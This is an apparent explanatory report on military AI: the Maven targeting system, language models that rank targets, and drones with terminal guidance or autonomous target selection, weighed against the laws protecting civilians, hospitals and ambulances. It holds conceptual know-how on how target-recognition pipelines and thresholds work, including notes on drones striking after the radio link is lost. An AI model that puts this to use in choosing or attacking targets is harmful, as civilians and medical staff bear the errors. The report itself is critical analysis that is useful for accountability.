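# Military AI on the battlefield and its health consequences for civilians and medical personnel

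## What military AI is and how the law of war protects civilians and medical care

Military artificial intelligence (AI) is software that armed forces use for work that would otherwise need human perception or judgement, such as recognising a vehicle in drone footage or ranking a list of possible targets. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which assists the victims of war and promotes the law that governs it, uses the term more widely in its *Frequently asked questions* on the subject, to include logistics, surveillance, cyber operations and intelligence analysis. The uses that affect health most directly are software that helps people choose what to attack and software inside weapons.

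Doctors, ambulance crews and investigators have recorded the effects of bombs and drones in detail, but they seldom know whether AI had a part in a given strike. A shrapnel wound looks the same whether an officer found the target on a map or accepted it from a list ranked by AI. Assessing how these uses of AI affect the health of civilians and the people who treat them therefore depends on separating harm done with AI from harm done by weapons that people chose and steered.

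### The steps of an attack

Armies divide an attack in different ways, but most versions can be reduced to five steps: find, identify, approve, strike and assess. They can use AI at each step.

To find targets, forces collect drone video, satellite images, radar returns and intercepted communications, usually far more than analysts can review. Image-recognition software can search the video and images for launchers or vehicles, and other programs can link scattered records about one person or building. Identification means working out what has been found and whether it is a military target. At this stage, the software produces a classification based on statistical inference, for example that a man's phone use resembles that of known fighters.

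A commander or an officer with delegated authority decides whether to approve the attack, judging whether it is lawful and worth making, and which weapon to use. Software can recommend a weapon or estimate how many civilians are nearby. Some command systems now include large language models, the technology behind chatbots, to summarise intelligence and draft courses of action, according to Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), a briefing for United Nations talks. The strike itself may involve a pilot, a gun crew or a drone operator, and sometimes onboard software that steers the weapon or picks what it hits. Afterwards the force assesses what it struck and whom it killed, and can use image software to compare pictures from before and after the strike. If it miscounts dead civilians as fighters, it will not notice that it killed civilians.

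Human Rights Watch warns against treating AI as a single weapon, since militaries mostly use it as layers of connected systems. A strike may use AI at one step or several, and an error made while finding a target can carry through to the strike if nobody checks it. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output with too little checking, makes this more likely. Human control, by contrast, is a person's practical ability to understand, judge, limit and stop a use of force. An officer who approves every target may still have little control if, for example, the screen does not show why the software flagged a house or there is no time to ask.

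### Four degrees of AI involvement

Attacks differ in how much they leave to software. Four degrees cover the range.

| Degree | Who or what selects the target | Example |
|---|---|---|
| None | A person, who also steers and fires the weapon | An operator flies a remotely piloted drone into a truck by video link |
| Terminal guidance | A person; onboard software then steers the last part of the flight | An operator marks a tank on the screen, and the drone holds its course after jamming cuts the radio link |
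| Decision support | A person, after software has proposed, ranked or described targets | An officer reviews targets in the Maven Smart System, a US command platform |
| Autonomous selection | The weapon, from sensor data, after a person has activated it | A munition circles an area until its sensors match a stored radar signature, then dives |

The distinction between terminal guidance and autonomous target selection causes the most confusion. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), a position paper, defines an autonomous weapon system as one that selects and applies force to targets without human intervention after activation. Such a weapon carries a "target profile", a generalised description such as the shape, heat signature or speed of a type of military vehicle, and strikes when its sensors detect a match. The user knows the profile but not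 which object will trigger the strike, or exactly when and where. Terminal guidance software, which locks on to a target a person has already chosen, falls outside this definition, as do decision-support systems. A drone that loses the chosen tank and fixes on a different vehicle by itself meets the definition.

An autonomous weapon does not have to use AI. The ICRC counts landmines as autonomous weapons because they apply force in response to whatever sets off their sensors. Mine injuries are therefore evidence about autonomy but not about AI. A single attack can also combine different degrees of automation. Software may produce the target list, and the strike may then be carried out by a pilot dropping an unguided bomb or by a drone with terminal guidance.

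This report uses these four degrees to judge what a piece of evidence can show. A hospital's log of blast injuries is consistent with all four, as is a video of a drone hitting an ambulance. To determine which degree applies to an attack, an investigator needs other evidence, such as recovered electronics, an operator's testimony or the military's own account of its software. Even then, proof that a unit owned a system is weaker than proof that it used the system in a particular strike. Proof of use does not establish that the system caused the strike either, since the officer might have picked the same target without it.

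### The rules on attacks

International humanitarian law governs conduct in armed conflict and includes the four Geneva Conventions of 1949. Most of its written rules on choosing targets are in Additional Protocol I of 1977, whose text appears in the ICRC's *Protocols Additional to the Geneva Conventions of 12 August 1949* (2010). By April 2010, 169 states had joined the protocol. The United States and Israel have not, but the ICRC explains in its legal casebook that rules on the conduct of hostilities also exist as customary law, both in wars between states and in civil wars. Article numbers below refer to Protocol I unless another treaty is named.

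Distinction is the duty to attack only combatants and military objectives, never civilians or civilian objects (Articles 48, 51 and 52). Under Article 52(2), an object is a military objective only if it makes an effective contribution to military action through its nature, location, purpose or use, and if destroying or capturing it offers a definite military advantage at the time. A tank is military by nature, but a house becomes a lawful target only in particular circumstances, which can change within minutes. Civilians lose their protection from attack only while they take a direct part in hostilities (Article 51(3)).

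In case of doubt, a person counts as a civilian (Article 50(1)), and a similar presumption applies to homes, schools and other normally civilian objects (Article 52(3)). The Protocol does not specify how much doubt triggers these presumptions, so if software rates a match at 80 percent, the commander must judge whether the remaining 20 percent is too much. Article 51(4) also prohibits weapons that cannot be directed at a specific military objective. The ICRC argues that this covers an autonomous weapon whose user cannot understand or predict its output, and compares using one to "blind firing".

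The rule of proportionality bans attacks whose expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the expected military advantage (Articles 51(5)(b) and 57(2)(a)(iii)). The test concerns what the attacker expected beforehand, so the death toll does not by itself show whether an attack was lawful. The judgment therefore depends heavily on the estimate of how many civilians are nearby. Human Rights Watch points out that a system may understate expected civilian harm or overstate the military advantage, and an officer who accepts its figures without checking them then bases the proportionality judgment on wrong information.

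Article 57 requires those who plan or decide on an attack to take precautions. They must do everything feasible to verify that the target is military and to choose weapons and methods that keep civilian losses down. They must cancel or suspend the attack if the target turns out to be civilian or specially protected, and must warn civilians in advance unless circumstances do not permit it. Article 58 requires defenders, as far as feasible, to keep military objectives out of densely populated areas.

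Much of the legal argument about AI depends on the meaning of "feasible". States commonly take it to mean what is practicable in all the circumstances at the time, including military ones. An army might therefore argue that the pace of battle left no time for more checking. Human Rights Watch answers that a party cannot create the time pressure and then use it as an excuse. If a commander chose a fast AI-enabled method, the commander is responsible for the lack of time. That seems the better reading, because otherwise an army could reduce its duties by buying faster software. It is harder to apply when an incoming attack forces the pace.

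Fighters also have some protection. Article 41 forbids attacks on anyone who is hors de combat, meaning out of the fight through wounds, sickness, capture or surrender, provided the person commits no hostile act and does not try to escape. The rule covers anyone the attacker recognises, or should recognise, as being in that state. A drone pilot with a live video feed may see a soldier drop his rifle or stop moving, but an autonomous weapon relies only on its target profile. The ICRC finds the use of autonomous weapons against people difficult or impossible to reconcile with the principle of distinction, which is one reason it wants a treaty to ban that use.

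None of these rules mentions AI, but all of them require a person to make a judgement. The four degrees differ in when the person makes it and on what information. The pilot of a remotely piloted drone can break off the attack until the last second. With terminal guidance, the last reliable check may come when the operator marks the target. Decision support can leave the timing unchanged, but it alters what the officer knows or believes. With autonomous selection, the whole judgement has to be made by the time the weapon is activated. The ICRC interprets the rules to mean that the commander must then ensure in advance that every strike the weapon could make would be lawful, over the entire area and period in which it is active.

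### Medical staff, hospitals and ambulances

Medical care has protections beyond those for all civilians. Article 12 forbids attacks on medical units, which Article 8(e) defines to include blood transfusion centres and pharmaceutical stores as well as hospitals. Article 15 covers civilian medical personnel, and Article 21 covers medical vehicles. Article 10 extends the duty to "respect and protect" to all the wounded and sick, on any side. Respecting means not attacking or unduly obstructing, and protecting means taking feasible steps to help, such as keeping the road to a hospital open.

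Public debate often misses the limits of this special protection. In *Addressing the crisis of medical care in armed conflict*, a paper for the London policy institute Chatham House, Gillard (2026) explains that the protection covers only people whom a party to the conflict has assigned exclusively to medical work, and facilities and transports that belong to a party or have its authorisation. A doctor in an unauthorised clinic does not have this special protection, but she is still a civilian and nobody may target her. An attack on a lawful target may also damage a nearby hospital without breaking the law, if the attacker took precautions and the expected harm was not excessive. Gillard thinks that calling the protection absolute is harmful because it makes the law look more widely broken, and so less relevant, than it is.

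Article 62 protects civil defence workers, whose tasks include rescue, firefighting and first aid. Article 17 allows ordinary civilians to collect and care for the wounded on their own initiative. These provisions matter for double-tap strikes, in which a second strike on the same place hits rescuers and medical staff who came to help.

### When a hospital loses protection

A hospital loses its special protection only if it is used outside its humanitarian function to commit "acts harmful to the enemy", and only after a warning has gone unheeded. The rule is in Article 13 of Additional Protocol I, Article 19 of the Fourth Geneva Convention and, for military medical units, Article 21 of the First. The ICRC's *Reaffirming IHL's specific protection of hospitals* (2025) says both conditions must be met, so harmful use alone does not end the protection.

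The treaties do not define harmful acts. The ICRC, in *The protection of hospitals during armed conflicts*, gives examples such as using a hospital as a base for launching an attack, an observation post, a weapons depot or a shelter for able-bodied fighters. Article 13(2) lists what does not count as harmful, including armed guards, light weapons for self-defence, rifles taken from patients and not yet handed in, and the presence of wounded combatants. When in doubt, the ICRC adds, an attacker should presume that nobody is misusing the hospital.

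The warning comes first because it gives people a chance to stop the misuse or show that there was none. It must therefore describe the alleged conduct in enough detail for someone to investigate, and set a reasonable time limit where appropriate. Gillard gives an example that is closely relevant to automated surveillance. After a battle, many wounded fighters arrive at a hospital with their phones, and an enemy tracking phone signals could mistake the cluster for a communications unit. A hospital manager could explain this in one conversation, if somebody calls before the strike. A targeting process that takes only minutes from detection to attack has to leave time for that call. Some military manuals waive the warning when troops under fire from a hospital shoot back, although the treaty wording contains no such exception.

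An ignored warning still does not make the whole hospital a lawful target. *When loss of protection does not permit attack*, a 2026 article in the *International Review of the Red Cross*, makes this point. On the prevailing view, which Gillard shares, not every harmful act makes a hospital, or part of it, a military objective. For example, fighters who run a cable from a hospital's electricity supply to their tunnel commit a harmful act, but probably do not make that part of the hospital a military objective. Even if the building is a military objective, the rules on proportionality and precautions apply in full, and the attacker must spare the patients as far as possible.

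### The emblems

The signs of medical protection are the red cross, the red crescent and the red crystal, a red square frame standing on one corner against a white background. Protocol III of 2005 added the crystal, partly because some states and national societies had difficulties with the existing emblems, and gave all three equal status. Article 18 of Additional Protocol I directs the parties to a conflict to make their medical units identifiable, and an annex provides for light, radio and electronic signals as well. Article 38 prohibits misuse of the emblem, and the ICRC classes misuse to kill or injure an enemy as perfidy, a war crime.

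An emblem such as the red cross shows that medical staff and facilities are protected, but the preamble to Protocol III states that the duty to respect them does not depend on its use. An unmarked ambulance is therefore protected too. A program that recognised every red cross would still miss an unmarked clinic unless its operators knew of the clinic by other means.

One such means is notification under Article 12(3), which invites the parties to tell each other where their medical units are. Many medical organisations share coordinates with the armies around them. Gillard reports that coordinates should trace the whole perimeter, not just a central point. A single point in a targeting database could make the outer wards look like ordinary buildings.

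### Direct and indirect harm

Direct harm is death or injury from the weapon itself, through blast, burns, fragments or a collapsing building. Indirect harm affects people the weapon did not hit, such as a patient with kidney failure who dies after the dialysis unit closes, or a woman who gives birth at home because the road to the maternity ward is too dangerous.

The term "attack on health care" covers violence against, or obstruction of, medical staff, patients, facilities, transport or supplies. It is broader than "attack" in Protocol I, which means an act of violence against the adversary (Article 49). Holding up an ambulance at a checkpoint, for example, may be an attack on health care without being an attack under Protocol I. Listing an incident in a database of attacks on health care therefore does not establish that anyone broke the law.

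How far commanders must weigh indirect harm depends on how one interprets the proportionality rule. Article 51(5)(b) lists civilian deaths, civilian injuries and damage to civilian objects, but not lost services. The ICRC nevertheless wants attackers to weigh the "second- and third-order effects" on health care in the short, medium and long term. Gillard also includes foreseeable longer-term harm and the effect on hospitals when electricity and water supplies are damaged.

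Direct and indirect harm also leave different evidence. A death from a blast has a time and a place, and an investigator can sometimes trace a fragment to a type of weapon or a military unit. Indirect deaths appear months later as a rise in mortality or disease across a population, mixed with the effects of hunger and displacement. A study may be able to link that rise to the loss of hospitals, and the loss of hospitals to bombing, but health data cannot show whether AI helped choose the targets.

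## How AI software helps commanders find, rank and approve targets

The makers and users of the US military's Maven Smart System have described it more openly than those of any other AI decision-support system. Outsiders know about Israel's Lavender and Gospel systems, by contrast, mostly from journalists' investigations. Maven grew out of a project that the Pentagon set up in 2017 to search drone footage with image-recognition software. Google was an early partner but withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested, and Palantir, a data-analysis company, became the main contractor.

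The fullest public description of Maven is *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute. It draws on official demonstrations, unpublished Palantir documents and Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*. Nearly all of this material comes from people who built, bought or used Maven, so although it is good evidence of what the system can do, it is poor evidence of how often the system goes wrong.

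### From sensor data to a strike

Maven first merges data from many sources and puts it on one map. In 2024, US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, fed it data from 179 sources, and people in the industry told CSIS that the number has since grown significantly. The data can include drone video, satellite radar images, ground radar, intercepted signals and written documents. Many of the sensors store data in their own formats, and analysts used to consult several separate systems, sometimes working from printouts.

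Computer-vision models then search the live drone and satellite feeds. Developers train such a model on example images until it can find similar objects in new ones. When it finds a possible target, the software draws a yellow box around the object on the user's screen. The software can also count the vehicles or people in a picture.

An analyst confirms or rejects the label, which is a narrower task than approving an attack. An analyst who agrees that the box contains a truck has not established whether the truck is a military objective or who is in it.

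The next step is to match the target with a weapon. A recommendation algorithm proposes and ranks aircraft or other units that could carry out the strike, and the user compares the options. In the Pentagon's public demonstrations, according to CSIS, users compare time to strike, distance and fuel. None of these criteria measures harm to civilians, although the duty to take precautions includes choosing the weapon that limits such harm. Maven can show where civilians live on the same map, so an officer can take them into account, but the ranking may not account for them.

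The user can then order the strike from the same screen and watch the result through drone or satellite feeds. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026), an article for the Arms Control Association, adds that the system can review damage reports and produce a new target list within minutes. At that speed, a site that the first strike only damaged could return to the list while rescuers are still digging there. Klare reports no such case, but an officer who approves a repeat strike needs to know who has arrived at the site since the first one.

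Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said in March 2026 that targeting used to take eight or nine systems, with people moving detections between them by hand. Those handovers were slow, but they also gave another person a chance to notice a mistake. A unit that removes them has to decide where that check will now happen.

### What language models add

Palantir's Artificial Intelligence Platform connects Maven to large language models, which work mainly on text. Users can ask questions about documents they upload and build assistants for particular tasks. Sean Batir, a former chief technology officer for Maven at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses imagery for the US government, told Manson that the models help analysts interpret an enemy's intentions and develop possible courses of action. The models can also search for patterns over time in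 thousands of detections that computer vision has made from images.

CSIS describes a Palantir example in which Maven passed detections from a drone's sensors to an AI assistant, which recommended what to do next. According to Klare, a commander can also ask for lists of certain types of target, such as radar stations, missile batteries or senior officers, ranked by strategic importance. Claude, a model made by the American company Anthropic, provided these functions from late 2024 until the Pentagon replaced it in 2026.

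Software that ranks targets by importance comes closer to the commander's own judgement than software that only labels them. A label, such as one identifying a launcher in a picture, is either right or wrong and can be checked later. The importance of a communications mast relative to a supply depot depends on the campaign plan, and it also affects the judgement on proportionality.

Language models can give answers that reflect mistaken judgements in their training data, according to the undisputed facts in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), a ruling in a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon. A mistake in a language model's summary is harder to see than a bus mislabelled by computer vision, which the analyst can check by looking at the picture inside the yellow box. If an intelligence report calls a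 house "possibly" a command post and the summary drops the word "possibly", the officer has to open the original report to find out.

### Claims about speed

The United States began its air and missile campaign against Iran on 28 February 2026. In the first 24 hours it used Maven to help strike more than 1,000 targets, which CSIS calls a tenfold increase over what was possible before Maven. The White House counted more than 13,000 targets struck in 38 days. Stanley said Maven helped to reach that number (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*).

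According to an assessment that CSIS quotes, the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps used Maven in exercises in 2023 and 2024 to match the performance of the cell that handled urgent targets in the 2003 invasion of Iraq, with about 20 people instead of more than 2,000. An anonymous official at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency told Manson that computer vision makes targeting ten times faster and that language models make it another five times faster.

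None of these figures measures the software's contribution alone. The number of targets struck in a day also depends on how many aircraft and missiles are within range and how many targets planners had ready. The exercise compares staff numbers more directly, but it involved no real civilians, and the 20 people in the cell relied on others elsewhere who built the models and maintained the data. In the official's multipliers, "speed" could mean more targets per day or less time between detection and approval, which have different consequences for people near a target.

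A larger gap is the lack of data on accuracy. Outsiders would need to know how many of a system's labels were wrong, how often officers rejected its proposals, and how many strikes hit something other than what the force believed was there to judge whether a faster system is also safe. CSIS states that Maven can speed up targeting "without sacrificing analytical rigor or judgment quality", but gives no error rates or civilian casualty counts to support this. The White House said all 13,000 targets in Iran were legitimate, but Klare notes that *The New York Times* and other news media reported the destruction of civilian facilities.

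The rate at which officers rejected proposed targets would be especially informative. Rejecting one in five would mean the review was affecting which targets were approved. If they rejected only one in a thousand, either the software was extremely good or the review had become a formality, and only an independent check of the targets would show which.

### How long a person has for each target

The time available to review each target depends on how many reviewers and targets there are. Suppose, as an illustration, that 20 people reviewed 1,000 targets in 24 hours without rest. They would have 20 × 24 × 60 = 28,800 person-minutes, or about 29 for each target. If two people had to examine every target together, they would have about 14 minutes for each. A staff of 2,000 would have 48 person-hours per target.

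The staff of 20 comes from the exercise and the 1,000 targets from Iran, where the real staff was probably much larger, so the result is not an estimate of what happened there. The first day was also exceptional. The 13,000 targets over 38 days average about 342 a day, and the same 20 people, working around the clock, would have 84 minutes of one person's time for each. Whatever the true figure, that time has to cover validating the label, looking for civilians and medical sites, estimating the harm, taking legal advice and choosing a weapon.

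This arithmetic leaves out the work planners do on many targets months or years before a war. The file on an air-defence site may already contain a series of images, a legal review and an estimate of civilian harm, so an officer can approve the target in minutes without being careless. Many of the targets struck on the first day in Iran probably had such files, since the United States chose when to begin.

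For a prepared target, when someone last checked the file matters more than how long the final review took, because a building's use can change without its record being updated. Klare reports that Central Command's preliminary assessment of the strike on a primary school in Minab, Iran, pointed to maps that did not show that part of a former military base had become a school. Comparing the file with a recent image may be the most valuable use of review time, but a force that measures its performance by targets per day has little reason to set aside time for it.

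### How errors enter

Old records are the simplest source of error, and merging data can make them harder to notice. A ten-year-old entry and a drone image from this morning may appear on the same map in the same style. Unless the screen shows each record's age, nothing prompts the user to doubt the old one. If one agency's mistake has been copied into three databases, an analyst may also take the matching entries for independent confirmation.

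Software can mislabel an object because it resembles something in the training images, as a drilling rig on a lorry might resemble a missile launcher, or because those images didn't include that type of vehicle or the local style of building. When real targets are rare, most of the objects labelled as targets can be harmless even if the error rate is low, and accuracy figures can conceal this. In an invented example, an area contains 10,000 vehicles, of which 100 are launchers. The software finds 90 of the launchers and wrongly flags 1 percent of the other 9,900 vehicles, producing 99 false alarms. More than half of the vehicles it flags are therefore not launchers. The same problem affects any search for rare objects among many ordinary ones.

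Confidence scores can also mislead. A model may give a label a score of 0.9, and a busy reader may take this to mean that the target is 90 percent certain. The score measures how closely the object fits what the model learned. It matches the actual chance that the label is correct only if developers have tested the model on similar scenes and adjusted the scores to fit the results, so a score that is reliable in the desert may not be in a city. Even a well-adjusted score applies only to the label, and not to whether a man beside a launcher is a soldier or a mechanic, or whether there is a clinic behind the wall.

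Disconnected databases are the most direct danger to medical care. The coordinates that medical organisations share with armies help only if they reach the screen where the officer picks targets. If nobody has loaded a hospital's record, the officer sees the same blank space on the map as if there were no hospital. Maven exists partly to connect these databases, and 179 merged sources are surely better than nine separate terminals, but the merging is incomplete. In April 2025 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found duplicated work and restrictive data rules in the Pentagon's wider effort to connect its command systems, according to CSIS.

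A person can still catch the error in each of these cases, and official descriptions of Maven rely on that. Nilza Amaral, a researcher at Chatham House whom Klare quotes, fears that automation bias will make approval "a mere formality". The speed figures do not show whether she is right, because they count careful and careless approvals the same way.

### The defenders' case

Supporters of Maven reply that the older way of working was not especially careful. During the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, US drones recorded far more video than analysts could watch. Some of it was never reviewed, so evidence that a building was full of families could go unseen. A technology officer at the satellite company Maxar told CSIS in 2022 that one analyst would need 85 years to look through a single day of the company's images.

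Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first directed Project Maven, said in 2026 that his analysts used to spend about 97 percent of their time gathering data and 3 percent analysing it. If software gathers the data, analysts can spend most of their time working out what it means. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said of the war in Iran that AI tools helped leaders "cut through the noise" and make smarter decisions faster than the enemy could react.

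The argument is sound but incomplete. An officer who can see the drone feed, the hospital list and the population map together can better protect civilians than one who has to telephone three offices. Image software could also help with outdated target files, for example by flagging every prepared target whose surroundings have changed since the last review.

But a commander can use the saved time to strike more targets or run the cell with fewer people, instead of examining each target for longer. These are the gains that officials and analysts advertise, citing a tenfold rise in targets and a hundredfold cut in staff. Cukor's percentages would support the defenders' conclusion if the military also showed that the minutes spent on each target had risen, which it could check in its own logs.

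### Maven's spread

The number of Maven Smart System users has grown quickly. CSIS gives a reported figure of more than 20,000 in May 2025. James Mazol, a senior Pentagon research official, said in September 2026 that the total had risen from about 50,000 in January to over 100,000, with much of the growth following the start of the Iran war. An expanded licence for the Marine Corps took effect on 1 October (Vincent, 2026, *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access*), and the service has opened the system to all its commands (Terrill, 2026, *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*). In November the Coast Guard included it in a modernisation plan (Harper, 2026, *Coast Guard’s updated Force Design plan includes Maven Smart System*). NATO allies also use the system, according to CSIS.

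Not all of these people choose targets. *Cameron Stanley* (Edwards, 2026), a report on the chief digital and AI officer's plans, says Maven now also supports logistics, readiness and budgeting. The user count therefore overstates how many people are involved in attacks. Almost every unit may soon have Maven accounts, so having them will become weaker evidence that a unit used Maven to choose what it struck.

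In March 2026 Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered officials to make Maven a permanent program of record, with a regular place in the defence budget. The Pentagon's budget request for 2027 includes $2.3 billion for Maven and a related system. *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* (Vincent, 2026) reports that after the administration renamed the Pentagon's AI office in the autumn, outside experts urged the office to publish more about its work, as it used to do.

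### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

In late 2025 the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept two, on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare. To explain the second, its chief executive wrote in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026) that fully autonomous weapons might one day be critical to national defence, but that current AI models were too unreliable to power them and would endanger troops and civilians.

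Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* reported that the Pentagon said it did not want to develop autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement. The dispute was therefore more about whether a supplier may set any limits than about the Pentagon's stated plans. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the company that no vendor would have a veto over the department.

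Anthropic's ban on autonomous warfare existed only in the contract. The California court found that the company had no technical means of enforcing it and could not directly see how the military used Claude. The ban also did not apply to Maven, because a person approves each target there. Claude could therefore help rank targets in Iran without breaching the ban, and the ban did not protect civilians if that person approved a target in a hurry.

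On 27 February 2026, the day before the war began, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth moved to designate the company a supply-chain risk. The designations rested on two different laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts. On 27 August a California court ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the other law by two votes to one, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). The majority held that the defence secretary was responsible for balancing the risks of a new technology, according to the summary in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Constantin's *Anthropic asks the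 full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026) explains that the dissenting judge thought the law was about sabotage and similar manipulation, and did not cover a contractor that openly enforces its own terms.

Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the court would probably grant it.

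The military has meanwhile replaced Claude. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said in September that Maven had moved to other models months earlier and that its users liked the newer versions of ChatGPT and found Grok faster, according to Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*. His reported remarks concern speed and user satisfaction. Any error rates the military measured with Claude do not apply to the models that replaced it, which need their own testing on the tasks officers give them.

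## How weapons guide themselves and choose targets, and where they have been used

With Maven, a pilot, missile crew or drone operator still carries out the strike. Some weapons also carry their own software, which usually only steers them after launch towards something a person has picked. A few can reportedly search for targets themselves, but the evidence that they have done so in combat is weaker than the headlines suggest.

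### From target profile to impact

A weapon that selects its own targets starts with a target profile. For a drone with a camera, the profile is typically a neural network trained on pictures of, say, tanks and lorries, together with limits the user sets before launch, such as a search area. In flight, the software searches each camera frame for regions that look like objects (detection) and gives each one a label and a score (classification). If the label matches a target type and the score is above a set threshold, the software follows the object from frame to frame (tracking) and converts its position in the picture into steering commands until the drone hits it (attack). If several objects qualify, the software also needs a rule for ranking them.

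People shape all of these steps before launch. They set the threshold for identifying a target before they know which street the drone will search. With a lower threshold, the drone finds more real targets but also hits more things that are not targets. The software can complete these steps without checking for bystanders.

Terminal guidance needs only the tracking and attack steps, because the pilot has already found and identified the target on a screen. Adding detection and classification lets a drone select targets itself, though its airframe may look the same. This upgrade now takes only cheap civilian computers, according to AIN's *Автономна далекобійна зброя РФ*, a Ukrainian-language investigation of Russia's long-range weapons led by the Molfar Intelligence Institute. The investigation adds that even a 25 percent error rate would matter little to an attacker with enough drones. At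 that rate, 250 drones in a wave of 1,000 would go wrong, with serious consequences for people on the ground.

Weapons have been able to select their own targets for decades, but the early systems react to much narrower signals. Since the 1990s, Israel's Harpy drone has been able to circle until it finds a radar transmitter and then dive into it (InternetUA, *Без втручання людей. Шведський безпілотник зі ШІ сам обрав ціль*, 2026). Ship-defence guns such as the American Phalanx use radar to pick out fast objects heading for the ship, and can fire without a further order once the crew has switched them to automatic. Few civilian objects transmit like an air-defence radar or approach a warship at the speed of a missile, but many look like military objects to a camera. Soldiers drive ordinary pick-ups, and a wounded man on the ground looks much like one taking cover.

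Weapons were also navigating by pictures in the 1980s, when Tomahawk cruise missiles compared images of the ground below with stored ones. According to Euromaidan Press (2026), Ukraine's defence ministry describes a modern version in which long-range drones match roads and rivers to satellite images when jamming disrupts GPS. This gives the drone its position, but a person still chooses its destination. An "AI drone" in a news report may therefore use AI only to navigate.

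In a Swedish trial in January 2026, a small BAE Systems drone running Scaleout's software detected several objects on a snowy test range, ranked an armoured engineering vehicle as the most valuable and dropped explosives on it, InternetUA reports. A pilot stood by with a working link but did not intervene. The drone still relied on a map that people had drawn (Amir, 2026, *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it*). The trial showed that these steps work together on a small aircraft, but it gives little evidence of how the drone would perform on a street with buses and ambulances. Pentagon Directive 3000.09 requires autonomous weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, but what counts as appropriate is somewhat unclear, according to Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine*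 (2026).

### Why jamming led to terminal guidance

Most small attack drones in Ukraine have depended on a radio link that carries video to the pilot and commands back to the drone. Jammers overwhelm the link with noise, and hills or buildings can block it as the drone descends, so pilots tend to lose control close to the target. Jamming has brought down thousands of drones early, according to The Gaze, a Ukrainian outlet summarising a Reuters report.

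Russia and Ukraine have both worked on machine vision for drones since at least mid-2023. According to the Institute for the Study of War (2025), the software stores an image of the target and stays locked on even if the target moves. Ukrainian drones use it to fly the last few hundred metres, according to the BBC's *The new AI arms race changing the war in Ukraine*. A Ukrainian pilot with the call sign Mex told Reuters that without it he could never have hit what appeared to be a tank about 20 kilometres away. Forces News, a British military outlet, repeats a claim that the software makes a novice pilot four times as effective, but does not say who measured this or how.

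The Russian Molniya, a winged drone made of foam and plywood, works in a similar way. CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* explains that its standard software follows an object that stands out through contrast and movement, but cannot tell a tank from a tractor. The software needs little computing power and avoids the weight of the long fibre-optic cable that some other drones trail to escape jamming. The basic Molniya reportedly cost about $300 at first, while Russia's better-known Lancet costs around $50,000.

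Some of the software can recognise objects as well as hold a mark. In Pavlov and Hunder's *Ukrainian Drones Use AI to Hit Targets Despite Jamming*, Mex says that his system has learned to recognise cars, motorcycles and other objects, and that it adjusts to the car when he places a mark during the approach. Civilians also drive cars and motorcycles. If the pilot's mark is imprecise and two cars are close together, the software may determine which one the drone hits. The pilot has still chosen the place and the moment, so this is closer to terminal guidance than to autonomous selection, but the boundary is less clear than the definitions suggest.

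### People who arrive after the lock-on

If an ambulance pulls up beside the target after lock-on, the pilot can turn the drone away only if the link still works and the drone accepts an abort command. The software is meant for situations where jamming has cut the link, and in those situations nobody can call off the attack.

Forces News puts the final phase at 500 metres. A drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour, a speed assumed here for illustration, covers that distance in 18 seconds. In that time an ambulance travelling at 50 kilometres an hour covers 250 metres and can easily come from outside the camera's view. If the pilot locked on from 2.5 kilometres away, the drone would take 90 seconds to arrive, and the ambulance could travel 1.25 kilometres.

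A red cross on an ambulance would make no difference to software that tracks only contrast and movement. Such software can also switch to another object that overlaps the target in the image, such as a vehicle passing in front of it. If the pilot cannot cancel the strike after lock-on, the check before lock-on has to account for people who might arrive in the next minute, such as rescuers on their way to the site of an earlier strike.

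Artillery crews cannot recall a shell either, and a shell is usually less accurate than a guided drone. A jammed drone is also dangerous, because it can fall at random with its explosives on board. Terminal guidance could therefore reduce some accidental harm while removing a late chance to spare people. Nobody appears to have measured which effect is larger. Its effect on deliberate attacks is clearer. If a pilot chooses to hit an ambulance, the software makes a hit more likely, and a jammer on the ambulance's roof protects the crew less.

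### The share of drones that use AI guidance

No reliable figure exists for the share of drones that use AI guidance. Pavlov and Hunder report that Ukraine has introduced dozens of guidance systems and installed some of them in thousands of drones. Vision of Humanity, a site run by the Institute for Economics and Peace, puts Ukraine's production capacity in 2025 at nearly five million drones. If 30 systems were each installed in 3,000 drones, the total would be 90,000, or 1.8 percent of five million, and if each were installed in 10,000, the share would be 6 percent. These are guesses about the order of magnitude, since capacity differs from output and only some of the systems were installed in thousands of drones.

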